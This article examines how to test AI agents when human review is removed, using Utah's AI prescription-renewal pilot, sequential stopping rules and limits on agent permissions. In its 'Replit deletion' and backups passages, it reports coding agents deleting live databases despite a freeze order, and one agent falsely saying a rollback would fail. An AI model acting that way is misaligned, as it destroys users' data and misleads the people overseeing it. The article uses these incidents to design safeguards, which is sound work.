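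The pilot does not use random assignment. As of August 2026, a doctor still had to approve every renewal, so the results so far are only a record of doctors' approval decisions. The plan for the later phases goes much further toward removing human review.

The system belongs to Doctronic, a company whose chatbot answers health questions. Prescribing normally requires a license, but Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can waive such rules for companies testing new technology. Its *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms. Although the document is labeled a draft and dated 2026, the parties signed it in October 2025. The agreement runs for 12 months, and the Office can extend it once by up to a year.

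### What the AI can renew

A patient proves their identity and photographs the label of a current prescription. The system compares the label with pharmacy records from Surescripts, a prescription data network, then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent changes in health. If the answers fit medical guidelines, it approves another 30, 60 or 90 days' supply. If the information conflicts or the case looks complicated, it must pass the request to a doctor. Patients consent to take part and can ask for a doctor at any point. Pharmacists can also refer a renewal back to a doctor.

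The list of eligible drugs has 192 entries, mostly for long-term conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes, asthma and depression. The AI can't start a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) adds in a May memo that the list leaves out injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. The last exclusion looks incomplete. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) points out that the list includes levothyroxine, a thyroid drug that requires blood tests for safe use.

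The drugs on the list vary widely in risk. They include vitamin E and ibuprofen, but also five drugs that prevent blood clots and can cause serious bleeding. If the first 250 patients were spread evenly over the 192 drugs, only six or seven would be taking one of those five. Even if all seven renewals were correct, the error rate for those drugs could still be as high as 35%, so a good overall result would provide almost no evidence about errors on the most dangerous drugs.

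### When the doctors step back

| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every decision, before the renewal goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5% to 10% of renewals each month |

Published accounts disagree about these rules. Nonalgorithmic gives the first limit as 250 requests in each group of medicines, and Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that doctors will check only 10% of cases in phase two. Under the agreement, the 250 are patients across the whole system, and phase two covers every decision. The difference matters, since the list sorts its drugs into nine groups, and 250 for each would make 2,250. (The Office can amend the plan in writing, so the other accounts may reflect later changes.)

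The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), a letter to the state's medical board, promises that Doctronic must demonstrate consistent safety before each new phase, so reaching 250 patients isn't supposed to be enough on its own. But the agreement sets no passing score for any of its benchmarks, including how often doctors agree with the AI. Officials could see 91% agreement and only then decide whether it was good enough.

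Nothing triggers an automatic halt either. If Doctronic fails to meet its obligations, the Office can demand a plan to fix the problem and cancel the agreement if the plan is inadequate. Either side can also end the agreement at any time, for any reason. The state can therefore stop the pilot, but it hasn't committed to doing so at any particular level of harm.

Phase three comes closest to measuring the AI's standalone error rate over the long run. The state's letter describes the monthly sample as random, but the agreement calls only for "structured" sampling. A random sample of renewals that no doctor had approved in advance would give an unbiased estimate of the errors a doctor can spot afterwards. It still wouldn't be an unsupervised holdout, because every renewal would skip advance approval and chance would decide only which ones were reviewed later.

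The sample would also be very small at the pilot's present size. The AI completed fewer than 600 renewals from January to September, an average of at most 67 a month. Checking 5% to 10% of them would cover about three to seven a month, or 40 to 80 a year. If a year of checks found no errors, the true error rate could still plausibly be as high as about 7% with 40 cases, or 4% with 80.

### The first five months

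In May, the state published results for the first five months. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a doctor.

Two figures have circulated for how often doctors accepted the recommended renewals. According to Fierce Healthcare, the first doctor agreed in 91% of cases. In the other 9%, that doctor wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, and a second doctor then looked at the case and usually thought the existing information was enough. At least one of the two doctors accepted the renewal in 97% of cases.

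At these rates, 1,000 decisions would break down as follows:

| AI's decision | Doctors' view | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | First doctor agreed | 655 |
| Renew | First doctor wanted more information, second doctor agreed with the AI | 43 |
| Renew | Neither doctor agreed | 22 |
| Pass to a doctor | Doctor agreed this was appropriate | 193 |
| Pass to a doctor | Doctor thought the AI was too cautious | 87 |

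The 97% favors the AI because nobody rechecked the 91% of renewals that the first doctor had accepted. Suppose a second doctor had read every recommended renewal and also objected to 9% of them. Both doctors object to 3%, so each would have objected alone to another 6%. The AI's score would then be 85% if both doctors had to agree with it, 91% if only the first did, and 97% if agreement from either one was enough.

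Later figures are harder to interpret. Nonalgorithmic, drawing on state data that reporters obtained, puts the number of requests from January to September at 2,317, of which the AI completed fewer than 600. That is at most 26%, far below the earlier 72%. Many requests probably fail before the AI reaches a decision, for example because the drug isn't on the list or the patient gives up at the identity check. If the AI still recommended renewal in 72% of its decisions, 600 renewals would imply about 830 decisions and nearly 1,500 requests that never reached one.

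Nonalgorithmic also reports 13 renewals that raised safety concerns and on which both reviewing physicians disagreed with the AI. If doctors reviewed all completed renewals, those 13 are at least 2% of them.

The physicians behind the five-month results worked for Doctronic. Early in the pilot, Michelle Mello of Stanford criticized the lack of a plan for independent evaluation (Stanford FSI, *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*). The state has since started its own review, which by November relied on ten volunteer clinicians. In October, it also announced outside evaluators and new AI pilots in areas such as acne care and postpartum physical therapy (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*).

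Doctronic said it expected to move to fully automated refills soon, according to a July Associated Press report, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026). About a month later, Fierce Healthcare still described the pilot as being in phase one.

### What agreement leaves out

For mistakes that a doctor can see in the file, the phase-one record works well.

But the doctors judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention a new diagnosis of kidney disease and the AI had no record of it, the AI and the doctor could both approve the wrong drug, and the case would count as agreement.

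Suppose 40 of 1,000 recommended renewals are wrong, 30 because the file was missing information and 10 because the AI misread it. The doctor catches all 10 misreadings but none of the other 30 errors, and also questions 80 correct renewals. The agreement rate is then 91%, the same as in Utah. The 9% disagreement rate is more than twice the true error rate of 4%, yet 30 of the 40 errors still reach patients.

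The doctors were also reviewing decisions the AI had already made, and those decisions may have swayed them, as Claude Code's choices swayed the analysts in Anthropic's trial. They judged whether a renewal was appropriate, not what happened after the patient took the pills.

There is little evidence on whether the AI's renewals have harmed patients. About three months in, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page on the pilot, recorded no reports of serious safety incidents and rated the disagreements between the AI and doctors as "minor-to-moderate" risk at most. Doctronic has to report any harm it learns about, but it may not learn of much. A patient who faints from a drop in blood pressure will probably go to an emergency room or their usual doctor, who may not connect the fainting with an online renewal.

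Even with perfect reporting, if none of the first 250 patients came to harm, the harm rate could still be as high as about 1.2% by the rule of three. That limit would apply only to the AI and doctors together.

### Early patients and later ones

Releasing cases by count is easy to explain, and if the AI has a major defect, doctors will probably find it while they can still block the prescriptions. In phase two, all 1,000 patients' renewals would also be graded, instead of a tenth of them.

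Error rates are hard to compare between phases because the mix of patients may change. The Office acknowledges in its memo that it doesn't know how the people who choose the service differ from other patients. The first users may be healthier or more comfortable with technology than later ones. Suppose the AI gets 2% of renewals wrong for patients with simple needs and 6% for patients with complicated ones. If 80% of patients in phase one have simple needs, the error rate is 2.8%. If only 40% do in phase two, it rises to 4.4%, and officials might attribute the increase to the loss of prior review when it came from the change in patients.

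The AI may change as well. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more of the cases on which it was too cautious. Approving all 87 of those in the table would raise renewals from 720 to 807 per 1,000 decisions. In practice the tuned system would probably also approve some of the 193 that doctors thought it was right to pass on. The phase-one results would then describe an AI that no longer existed. (The Office says it isn't in a hurry to reduce caution.)

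In May, the Office proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, from the list of eligible drugs. Doctronic hopes to add injectables such as GLP-1 drugs later.

### What random assignment would add

Utah could solve the comparison problem in phase two by ending prior review for a random half of the next 1,000 patients, instead of all of them, and keeping it for the other half. Both groups would use the same version of the AI in the same months and, apart from chance, have the same mix of illnesses. Any lasting difference in their health or their supply of medicine would then come from the timing of the review.

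Each patient should stay in one group for all their prescriptions. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other co-founder, says many people return almost immediately for a second or third drug, and drugs can interact.

Releasing renewals for only a random share of patients would be safer than the present plan. Suppose each of the 1,000 patients gets one recommended renewal and neither doctor would accept 3% of the renewals, as in the first five months. Utah's phase two would release all 30 of these before a doctor saw them. Randomly assigning half the patients to release would let through about 15, and assigning one-tenth would let through about three. Those are still 15 or three more bad renewals than if everyone stayed in phase one. A later review would find them, but the patient might already be taking the drug. The state promises in its letter that review in phase two will come soon after the prescription,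 but the agreement sets no deadline.

A trial of this size could show whether faster renewals help patients. If 20% of patients ran out of medicine while waiting for a doctor's approval and 12% did without the wait, a trial with 500 patients in each group would measure that 8-point difference with a margin of error of about 4.5 points. At launch, the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) promised to track whether patients took their medicine on time, but three months later the Office had no robust evidence of any benefit.

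The pilot would have to be much larger before a randomized holdout, or any other design, could show directly that prior review wasn't preventing rare, serious injuries. Utah would need about 4,700 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in serious harm from 0.5% to 1%. At the pace of the first nine months, recruiting them would take more than eleven years.

### The medical board's objections

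On April 20, eleven of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They complained that they had learned of it only after it went live. They also argued that every refill requires a fresh assessment, because a patient may need a different dose, have developed side effects or have started another drug. Without one, a patient could stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

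The state refused by letter the next day, pointing out that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that a doctor was still checking every decision. It invited the board to look at the data, and they have since set up a joint working group.

The state's answer was reasonable for phase one, but it didn't address the board's concern about the AI renewing prescriptions on its own, which the later phases allow. Suspending the pilot during phase one wouldn't have protected patients from unreviewed renewals, since there weren't any. The board could have made a stronger demand by asking the state to publish, before phase two, which results would justify starting that phase and which would end it. One critic in KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026) wanted the state to redesign the program, partly so that it would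 produce usable long-term information.

### The dispute over health records

Critics also objected that the AI didn't have to consult a patient's full medical record. Surescripts shows which drugs a pharmacy dispensed, but it doesn't reliably show blood tests, blood pressure readings, new diagnoses or a specialist's note that the patient should stop taking a drug. Rules can't escalate a case based on data the system doesn't have, according to an article in *JAMA Internal Medicine* quoted by Nonalgorithmic.

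In its May memo, the Office considers three options: require the record or a free video appointment before any renewal, encourage patients to provide one or the other, or change nothing. It recommends encouragement, with Doctronic recording why patients decline. The Office argues mainly that many existing renewals also happen without a full record. Pharmacists can give emergency refills, telehealth doctors often have no earlier notes, and busy clinics approve some requests after a quick look. A requirement would also exclude some of the people the pilot is meant to help, since by one estimate 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider.

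The comparison with other services is fair, but it shows only that the AI's information may be no worse than theirs. The Office concedes in its memo that records matter most in managing chronic disease, which is what the pilot covers. It also argues that the drug list already excludes the medicines for which records matter most, but it proposes requiring current laboratory results on file before each release for patients on three blood thinners. For those drugs, the Office seems to have accepted much of the critics' case.

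Utah could measure how much the missing records matter without withdrawing review from anyone. For patients who agree to share their records, the AI would decide without the records, and a doctor would check its decision against the full record before the prescription went out. If the records led doctors to change 6 of 200 decisions, the estimated rate would be 3%, with a margin of error of about 2.4 percentage points. The result would apply only to patients who have a record and are willing to share it, so it would leave out many patients without a regular doctor.

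## Netflix: stopping a bad release early, and limiting what the agent can damage

Utah's agreement sets no level of harm at which the pilot must halt, whereas Netflix, the video streaming company, decides in advance what will stop a test. Netflix sends new software to a small random subset of devices and compares them in real time with devices running the old version. The measurements include how long the app takes to load and how often a video pauses to rebuffer. If performance gets worse, Netflix aborts the release. Lindon, who works at Netflix, describes the practice in a 2026 article for *ERCIM News*.

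This is a canary release with random assignment. It doesn't remove human review, because nobody approves individual video streams under the old version either. An organization testing an agent can use the same statistical method, which lets Netflix watch the results continuously without many false alarms.

### Why repeated checks raise false alarms

An ordinary significance test at the 5% level gives a false alarm 5% of the time if the analyst looks only once, at a sample size chosen beforehand. The chance of at least one false alarm rises to about 14% with five evenly spaced looks and about 19% with ten. An analyst who never stops looking will eventually get one. This happens because the measured error rate drifts up and down by chance, so an analyst who stops the first time it crosses the significance threshold can mistake a temporary fluctuation for a real change.

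Netflix can't avoid the problem by waiting until the end of a test to check the results, because a faulty version harms users more the longer it stays live. Lindon therefore argues for tests that stay valid under continuous monitoring. In *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*, Lindon and colleagues (2022) apply this approach to companies that release software often and so risk occasionally releasing a defect.

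Tests of AI agents have the same problem. *AV-AIVAT* (2026) simulated 2,000 comparisons between game-playing agents with no real difference between them. An analyst who continuously watched an ordinary confidence interval and stopped at the first favorable result would have claimed a difference in 61% of the comparisons, and half of those claims would have come within the first 59 hands. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) points out that a team makes this mistake in the other direction when it watches a dashboard and launches once the agent's success rate looks good enough.

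### A running score for an agent

An anytime-valid test keeps its false-alarm rate however often the analyst looks. Suppose an organization tolerates an error rate of 2% and fears one of 6%. It starts a score at 1 and updates it after each graded case in the slice. An error is three times as likely at 6% as at 2%, so each error multiplies the score by 3. A correct case is slightly less likely at 6%, so each success multiplies the score by 94/98, or about 0.959. After *n* cases with *k* errors, the score is

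$$M_n = 3^{k} \times \left(\tfrac{94}{98}\right)^{n-k}.$$

The organization stops the slice if the score reaches 20. If the true error rate is 2%, the average multiplier is

$$0.02 \times 3 + 0.98 \times \tfrac{94}{98} = 0.06 + 0.94 = 1.$$

The score then behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. Someone who starts with $1 and quits on reaching $20 can't leave with more than $1 on average, so the chance of reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20, however long the game lasts. The chance of a false stop is therefore at most 5%, and lower if the true rate is below 2%. This bound is called Ville's inequality, and *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) builds a general theory of testing on it.

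Staff can apply the rule without calculating anything:

| Errors so far | Stop if the latest error came by case |
|---|---|
| 3 | 10 |
| 4 | 37 |
| 5 | 64 |
| 7 | 119 |

At a true rate of 6%, the natural logarithm of the score rises by about 0.0267 per case on average. The logarithm of 20 is about 3, so we would expect to stop after roughly 110 cases. The exact average is nearer 126, because the score usually jumps past 20 rather than equalling it. By then the agent has made seven or eight errors, compared with about 60 in a full slice of 1,000.

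The rule is much worse at detecting error rates between 2% and 6%. One error raises the score about as much as 26 successes lower it, so the score tends to shrink whenever the true rate is below about 3.7%. At 3%, the slice would probably run to the end, even though the agent is making 50% more errors than the organization tolerates. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) averages many scores, each designed for a different rate above the tolerated one. An average of fair games is still fair, so the threshold stays at 20, but the rule takes slightly longer to stop the release when the true rate is 6%.

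The organization can use a second score to tell when the agent is doing well enough. Unlike the first, this score falls after an error, when it is divided by 3, and rises after a success, when it is multiplied by 98/94. If it reaches 20, the organization can conclude that the error rate is below 6%. That takes 72 cases if there are no errors. If the organization had committed to checking only once, it could have drawn the same conclusion from 49 cases without errors, so being able to check at any time requires 23 more cases.

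### What can go wrong with the score

The 5% guarantee holds even when cases aren't independent, as long as the chance of an error stays at or below 2% on every case, given everything that has already happened. A burst of errors from one misread policy document breaks that condition and can push the score far past 20, even if the long-run error rate is only 2%. Stopping the release then might be a false stop statistically, but most organizations would be glad to have stopped.

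An organization may also want to track several kinds of harm, each with its own score. With ten independent scores and a threshold of 20, the chance of at least one false stop could be as high as 40%. Raising each threshold to 200 brings that chance back to 5% or less, even if the scores are not independent. Netflix may monitor hundreds of metrics in one test, and Lindon recommends methods for this case that limit the share of alarms that are false.

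The score also reacts slowly after a long good record. After 300 cases at a 2% error rate, it typically falls to about 0.003. If the vendor then changes the model and the error rate rises to 6%, the score takes more than 300 further cases to reach 20. The organization should start a new score whenever the agent changes, and perhaps every month, though each restart adds another chance of a false stop.

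An early stop also distorts the estimated error rate. The score can reach 20 only if more than 3.7% of cases so far were wrong, so every slice that ends this way has an observed rate above 3.7%, even when the true rate is 2%. Three errors in the first ten cases justify stopping, but they don't mean that the agent gets 30% of cases wrong. Ramdas and colleagues describe confidence sequences, intervals that remain valid whenever the analyst stops. These are wider than ordinary intervals, so the organization learns less about the exact rate from a slice that stops early.

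### When errors come to light late

Netflix sees playback problems in real time, but a company may not learn for weeks that its agent refused a valid refund. The agent keeps handling new cases in the meantime.

*Evaluating the impact of outcome delay* (Mukherjee, Grayling and Wason, 2023) gives the example of a medical trial whose first check needs results from 66 participants. Each result takes a year and eight people join every month, so 96 more people have joined by the time of the check. If the trial stops then, their treatment was unnecessary.

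For an agent, the number of extra cases is the daily volume multiplied by the delay in days. If errors take two weeks to appear and the slice handles 100 cases a day, the agent handles another 1,400 cases before the stop and, at a 6% error rate, makes about 84 errors. That is more than ten times the damage the score allowed for. At 10 cases a day, the agent would handle 140 extra cases and make about eight errors.

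Mukherjee and colleagues describe a choice at each check between pausing recruitment and continuing while accepting the extra participants. An organization can compromise by capping the number of cases awaiting a result. With a cap of 50 and a two-week delay, it can add about 25 new cases to the slice each week. Starting 126 cases would then take about five weeks, and getting the last results would take two more.

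Every case should wait two weeks before it counts toward the score, whatever its result. Customers often report errors quickly, but a success is certain only after two weeks without a reported error. Suppose the agent handles 100 cases on the first day at a true error rate of 2%, and the organization enters errors immediately but successes only after two weeks. Three early errors would push the score to 27 before any success counted. The chance of at least three errors in 100 such cases is 32%, so the false-stop rate would be far above 5%. A separate rule can still stop the slice immediately after a severe error.

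### The Replit deletion

The running score counts every error equally and can trigger a stop only after at least three, so it doesn't protect against a disastrous first error.

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an app with an AI coding agent from Replit. After nine days of work, the agent deleted the app's live database, which held 1,206 executive records and more than 1,196 company profiles, according to SaaStr. Lemkin had ordered a freeze on changes and had given eleven warnings in capital letters. But the freeze was only an instruction to the agent. *Bounded Loops* (2026) notes that nothing in the execution path enforced it. The app also used one database for both development and live data, so the agent could reach the live records while working on the code.

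The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback wouldn't work. He recovered the data manually, Fortune (2025) reports. (Most of the details come from Lemkin. The Stack cautions that he hadn't published his full prompts and that Replit's quick-start guide already described a rollback covering database changes.)

The Replit incident didn't involve a holdout, but it shows why a small slice doesn't limit the severity of an error. Lemkin's project was a tiny part of Replit's traffic, and he still temporarily lost the whole database. In a company's slice, one case could also harm customers outside the slice. Suppose 1% of 100,000 cases go to an agent that can delete the entire customer table, and it does so once in 10,000 cases. The chance of that happening in the slice of 1,000 is about 10%. Cutting the slice to 100 cases would reduce the chance to about 1%, but the loss, if it happened, would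 be just as large.

Replit responded by separating the two databases, so the agent works on the development copy by default. It also announced a planning mode in which the agent can't change anything, though SaaStr doubted this would enforce a freeze.

### Limits on each case and on the total

The blast radius is the most damage the agent can do before it is stopped. Limiting it takes several controls, because each one leaves something uncovered. For an agent that handles small refunds, they might look like this:

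| Limit | Example | Damage it doesn't prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 50 cases a day | One very harmful case |
| Value per action | $20 per refund | Many small refunds |
| Total value | $500 a day | Harm other than lost money |
| Permissions | Can refund the order in question, can't delete anything | Mistakes with permitted actions |
| Delay | Refund leaves after two hours | A message the customer has already read |
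| Automatic stop | Score of 20, or one severe error | Errors nobody has noticed yet |

The traffic and per-refund caps alone would limit the agent's payouts to $1,000 a day only if it could issue no more than one refund per case. Aldridge and Krawciw (2026), in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, argue that a customer-facing agent needs a cap on its total as well as on each action.

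The trading firm Knight Capital had no such ceiling in 2012, when a software fault made its system send about four million orders in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders. Knight was left with several billion dollars of unwanted positions, according to City A.M.'s *Knight Capital fined $12m over trading mistake* (2013). The US securities regulator, the SEC (2013), found that the firm lacked adequate safeguards to limit its risks. Capping the number of customer orders at 212 would not have prevented the unwanted positions.

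The system has to deduct each action from the cumulative budget before the action runs, as in the design in *Bounded Agents* (2026). Otherwise, ten copies of the agent could each spend the same remaining $20, for a total of $200.

Restricting the agent's permissions is the most direct way to deal with the Replit problem. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) proposes letting an agent read live systems freely, requiring approval before it changes anything, and refusing deletions outright. Running a slice of cases unsupervised means relaxing the approval rule, but only for the actions under test. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance from Australia's cyber security agency (ASD's ACSC) and its American, British, Canadian and New Zealand counterparts, recommends giving agents the fewest privileges they need and no write access to logs. It also says organizations should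 use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks.

The software in *L3M* (2026) saves a file's old contents before the agent changes it, so the change can be undone. It also rates each tool by the least reversible thing the tool can do. *L3M* acknowledges that undoing a change can't take back what the outside world has already seen. *Parallax* (2026) therefore recommends human approval for irreversible external actions, such as sending an email. When an agent answers a small share of customers unsupervised, no one approves its emails before they go out, so the organization has to choose cases where a wrong email does little harm and a correction repairs most of it.

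Backups help only if the agent can't delete them too. In 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, in a single call. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that a 30-hour outage followed. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* reports that the cloud provider, Railway, later restored the data and extended its policy of waiting 48 hours before carrying out deletions. That delay leaves time to cancel a mistaken deletion.

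The organization should also trigger the automatic stop on purpose before the slice begins. *Bounded Loops* reports a fault in how its own system enforced a limit, although everything an operator could inspect looked correct. The paper suggests asking which test would fail if somebody deleted the enforcement code. For a slice, staff could feed in ten made-up cases with three errors and check that the eleventh goes to a person.

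Once the slice stops, all new cases should go back to human review, so enough reviewers need to be available to take them. Somebody then has to find and repair the errors, including unreported ones, because the misread policy that led to three complaints has probably also affected customers who never complained.

### When people step in

Staff watching the slice will sometimes see the agent about to make a mistake and want to prevent it. Whenever they step in, that case is supervised again, and the slice no longer shows what the agent would have done alone.

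Suppose the agent would get 60 of 1,000 cases wrong. Staff step in on 100 cases, including 40 of the 60. The estimate depends on how the analyst counts those 100:

| Treatment of the 100 interrupted cases | Calculation | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as correct | 20 ÷ 1,000 | 2.0% |
| Leave them out | 20 ÷ 900 | 2.2% |
| Count them all as errors | 120 ÷ 1,000 | 12.0% |
| Grade what the agent had decided to do | (20 + 40) ÷ 1,000 | 6.0% |

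Only the last method gives the right answer, and it requires a record of the agent's decision made before anyone changed it. The system should write the exact action, such as "refund $18 on this order", to a log that neither the agent nor the staff can edit, before carrying out or holding the action. If a person cancels or reverses it, the system adds a second entry with the time, the person and the reason. A grader who sees only the first entry can judge the agent's decision without knowing that a colleague objected to it.

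A delay makes this easier, because the agent commits to the refund two hours before the money leaves. But the delay should be for emergencies. If staff read through the queue and cancel whatever looks wrong, the organization has rebuilt the approval process it meant to remove. It would then be measuring the regraded log described earlier, which also misses the consequences of the agent's decisions.

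If staff interrupt a case with several steps, the log shows the agent's work only up to that point. The agent might have noticed its mistake at the next step, or made a worse one. The error rate should be reported as a range, with the interrupted cases counted as correct at the low end and as errors at the high end. If staff interrupt 10 of 1,000 cases, the range is one percentage point wide, which is tolerable next to a margin of error of ±1.5 points. If they interrupt 100, it is ten points wide, and the organization learns very little from the slice. Staff should therefore step in only for harms on a short written list, such as a threat to someone's safety or an irreparable loss, and leave ordinary errors until the case is over.

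A takeover on a fixed schedule distorts the measurement less. The Chinese lender's human callers took over every unpaid debt on day 6, regardless of how the AI had performed, so the comparison between the two groups stayed fair.

Automatic limits that will remain after the rollout need different treatment because they are part of the system under test. When a block on refunds over $20 sends a case to a person, the analyst should count it as neither an error nor a success for the agent alone. The analyst can then report three shares: cases the agent finished correctly, cases it got wrong, and cases it passed on. An agent that passes on 40% of its cases may have a very low error rate and still save little reviewing time.

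When the whole slice stops, some cases will be unfinished. Long cases are more likely to still be open, and the agent probably makes more mistakes on them, so dropping the unfinished cases would bias the sample towards short ones. The organization should keep them in the count, grade the agent's steps up to the stop, and treat the rest as unknown. If a string of minor errors caused the stop, the organization could also let the agent finish the harmless cases.

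## Consent and fairness for the people placed in the slice

Caps and automatic stops limit what an agent can do to the people in the slice, but those people still haven't agreed to be there. Unannounced experiments on customers became a public controversy in June 2014, when Kramer, Guillory and Hancock published *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*. For one week in January 2012, Facebook had experimented on the News Feeds of 689,003 users, hiding some positive posts from one group and some negative posts from another to see whether the mood of users' own posts would change.

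In Facebook's news feed experiment, users who saw fewer positive posts cut their own use of positive words by only about 0.1 percentage points, or one word in a thousand. People were angry mostly about consent. The paper treated acceptance of Facebook's general data policy as informed consent, although users didn't know about the experiment and couldn't opt out. The journal later published an expression of concern about this.

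An unsupervised slice is in one respect harder to defend than Facebook's experiment, because the organization knowingly removes a check that would have caught some mistakes. Facebook's software had always selected which posts people saw, and the experiment changed how it selected them.

### Who bears the risk

The usual defence of testing without consent is that the alternative exposes everyone. In the earlier example of 10,000 replies, reviewers stop 480 wrong ones. An organization that drops all review sends all 480 to customers. If it drops review for a random tenth, it sends about 48 and can still decide to keep review for the rest. Companies often change their policies for every customer at once, and few people expect them to ask for consent. Meyer (2019), in *Objecting to Experiments that Compare Two Unobjectionable Policies or Treatments*, a set of slides on health research, argues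 that hospitals, schools and businesses often have an ethical obligation to experiment to learn the effects of their own practices.

The defence depends on what the organization would otherwise have done. If it would have dropped review, the slice spares customers about 432 wrong replies, but if it would have kept review, the slice causes 48. Suppose the results would lead the organization to keep reviewing. The test lowers the expected number of wrong replies only if there was more than a 10% chance that the organization would otherwise have dropped review, because 10% of the 480 wrong replies expected without review is 48.

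Medical researchers usually justify random assignment by equipoise, which means uncertainty about which treatment is better for the patient. There is little such uncertainty here, because a customer in the slice has a 6% chance of a wrong reply instead of 1.2%. The reply may come faster, but most of the savings go to the company. The case for the slice therefore has to rest mainly on the harm being small and easy to repair.

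Random selection is fairer than letting a manager pick customers who rarely complain, because every eligible customer has the same chance of being chosen. But some of those chosen receive wrong replies, without being told, so that the organization can learn how often the agent makes mistakes.

The people in the slice also had no part in deciding that their cases were low-stakes. A wrongly refused $15 refund is trivial to a retailer but may be a day's food for the customer. Before it starts, an organization could show its list of eligible cases to a panel of customers and front-line staff. This review would be inexpensive and wouldn't affect the statistics. It would also avoid a complaint like that of Utah's medical board, which learned of the prescription pilot only after it went live.

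*An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* notes that social media platforms don't ask users for consent to A/B tests and rarely tell them about the tests. For sensitive topics, it suggests asking first, or explaining afterwards if advance notice would distort the result. Explaining afterwards suits a slice fairly well. A message two weeks later could tell customers that a program had handled their request without a person checking it, and ask whether anything was wrong. Some customers would report errors that graders had missed.

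### Do people object to experiments?

*Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019), which Meyer's slides discuss, reports 16 studies of public attitudes, with 5,873 participants and covering nine areas of life. Each participant read about a decision-maker who adopted policy A for everyone, adopted policy B for everyone, or ran a randomized test of the two. In one scenario, a hospital director wanted to remind doctors how to prevent deadly infections, and the two policies were posters and badges. People often approved of either policy for everyone but disapproved of the test.

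Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, reply that this pattern can appear even if nobody minds experiments. Suppose a restaurant chooses at random whether to give each customer a dessert with dairy or one with peanuts. If 30% of customers can't eat dairy and a different 30% can't eat peanuts, 30% will object to each dessert, but 60% will object to the random choice. A fair test compares each person's rating of the experiment with their rating of whichever policy they like less.

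Meyer's participants had each rated only one decision, so Dietvorst and colleagues had to estimate how the same person would have rated both policies. They asked 99 new people to rate both policies in seven of the nine scenarios, found a correlation of 0.33 between the two ratings, and paired the original ratings to match it. The experiments averaged 3.48 and the less-liked policies 3.44, so the aversion had disappeared. The average for the less-liked policies depends only slightly on the correlation, ranging from 3.40 at a correlation of 0.2 to 3.51 at 0.5.

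Dietvorst and colleagues left the other two scenarios, both medical, out of their reanalysis because they thought the descriptions were biased against the experiment. Readers learned only in the experimental version that the hospital director had two life-saving reminders available and was withholding one of them from each doctor.

Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020), in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments*, answered the statistical criticism by having the same people rate both policies and the experiment comparing them. In five studies with 1,955 participants, people often disapproved of the experiment even when they approved of both policies. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023), in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, discuss a team that reproduced the aversion to experiments when it repeated the original study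 directly, but got mixed results in six variations. That team concluded that the effect doesn't generalize, but Bas and colleagues object that the variations changed too many things at once to support that conclusion.

It seems likely that some people dislike experiments as such, though fewer than the first studies suggested. For a slice, the other cause of objections probably matters more. Dietvorst and colleagues argue that the controversial tests in real life contained something people would have disliked anyway. The dating site OkCupid, for example, lied to users about how well they matched a potential date. An organization can find out whether its slice has this problem by asking a few hundred customers whether they would accept an unchecked agent for everyone's small refunds. If many wouldn't, a better explanation of randomization isn't going to help. (If 95% would, that is reassuring,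 but it isn't consent from the other 5%.)

### Letting software choose the people

*Exploring or Exploiting?* (Bird, Barocas and colleagues, 2016) raises concerns about systems that run experiments on their own. These systems try different actions on different people and adjust how often they choose each action as results come in, often without anyone deciding to run a particular test. The paper raises questions about the effects on users and argues that some common protections work poorly against such systems.

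Software that selects the slice automatically could easily make it unfair unintentionally. Suppose 9,000 customers write in English and 1,000 in other languages, and the agent gets 4% of the first group's cases wrong and 20% of the second group's. Measuring each rate to within 2.5 percentage points requires about 237 customers from the larger group and 984 from the smaller one. Software set to measure both rates with equal precision would therefore put under 3% of the English speakers in the slice and almost all of the other customers, even though the agent serves them worse.

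Meaningful consent is also hard to get if software sets the assignment probabilities later, because the organization can't tell people their chance of exposure when it asks. Fixing the probability for each stratum in advance avoids this problem. If the organization does let software adjust the probabilities, it should at least set a maximum for every group and have a person approve any increase.

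### What EU law requires

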